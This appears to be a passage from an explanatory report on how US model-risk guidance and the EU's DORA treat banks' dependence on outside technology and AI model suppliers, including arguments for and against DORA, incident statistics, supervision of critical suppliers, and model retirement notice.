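US bank supervisors approached the problem through model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build, and to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable. They had statistical models in mind, but both requests would also suit the loan assistant's bank. Unlike DORA, the guidance didn't prescribe a list of contract terms.

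### Arguments for and against

Supporters of DORA's approach argue that a failure at one shared supplier can spread through the financial system. EU lawmakers gave this reason in the act itself, and the European Central Bank repeated the warning about concentrated outsourcing in November 2026. About one in five cyber incidents affecting euro area banks began with an outside supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) attributes a third of ICT failures to suppliers, based on the first annual report of incidents under DORA.

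The same report gives critics some support. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents, but the direct effect on customers was generally limited, according to Finance Magnates' *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread*. This could mean that firms' precautions work or that the reporting threshold is low.

Most of the open-source developers in Kim's study migrated late. That is a different argument for requiring exit plans, since many builders apparently won't plan unless someone makes them. A bank has far more staff and more to lose than a hobby project, so it might plan anyway, but an annual review of the plan would at least force somebody to check the shutdown dates.

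The objections are mostly about cost and duplication. The law firm Linklaters points out in *EU shares key guidance on DORA* that a broad definition of ICT services means more contract negotiations and a longer register. PensionsEurope, which represents pension funds, asked the Commission in 2024 to exclude regulated financial services because their providers already manage these risks under supervision. The Commission largely agreed. The supervisory authorities also concluded in December 2025 that the drawbacks of extending DORA to auditors appeared too great, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Joint ESAs report in response to the Commission's consultation* (2025).

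Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) advises AI suppliers to resist demands that go beyond what a customer's size and risk justify. Goodwin represents suppliers, but DORA itself also requires financial firms to apply its rules in proportion to their size and risk. A small lender with one document assistant would struggle to justify a full audit of the model provider.

The rules could also increase dependence on a few suppliers. Microsoft can afford a team that answers auditors' questions and negotiates DORA contracts with thousands of banks, while a small model company that can't may lose the sale. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it could be small, since banks already relied heavily on large cloud companies before DORA.

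### Has practice changed?

The authorities used the registers to choose the 19 critical suppliers. Oversight of all 19 has been fully operational since January 2026, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). In the same publication, a banking supervisor writes that banks still have gaps to close in how they manage suppliers and plan for continuity, and that on-site inspections will follow. Goodwin reports that AI suppliers now face questions from banks' compliance and technology-risk teams as well as from their buyers, and expects the checks to become as thorough as those for cloud services.

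In a July 2026 statement, the European Supervisory Authorities encouraged firms to keep inventories that include APIs and AI components, and to map the dependencies between them. Most of the statement concerns cyberattacks that use AI, and it doesn't discuss what to do when a provider retires a model. The authorities plan to include AI-related risks in their 2027 examinations of critical suppliers.

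There is little sign that DORA has improved the terms model providers offer to all customers, and Anthropic shortened its usual notice during the law's first year. Banks may have negotiated better terms in private contracts, but neither they nor the providers have published any.
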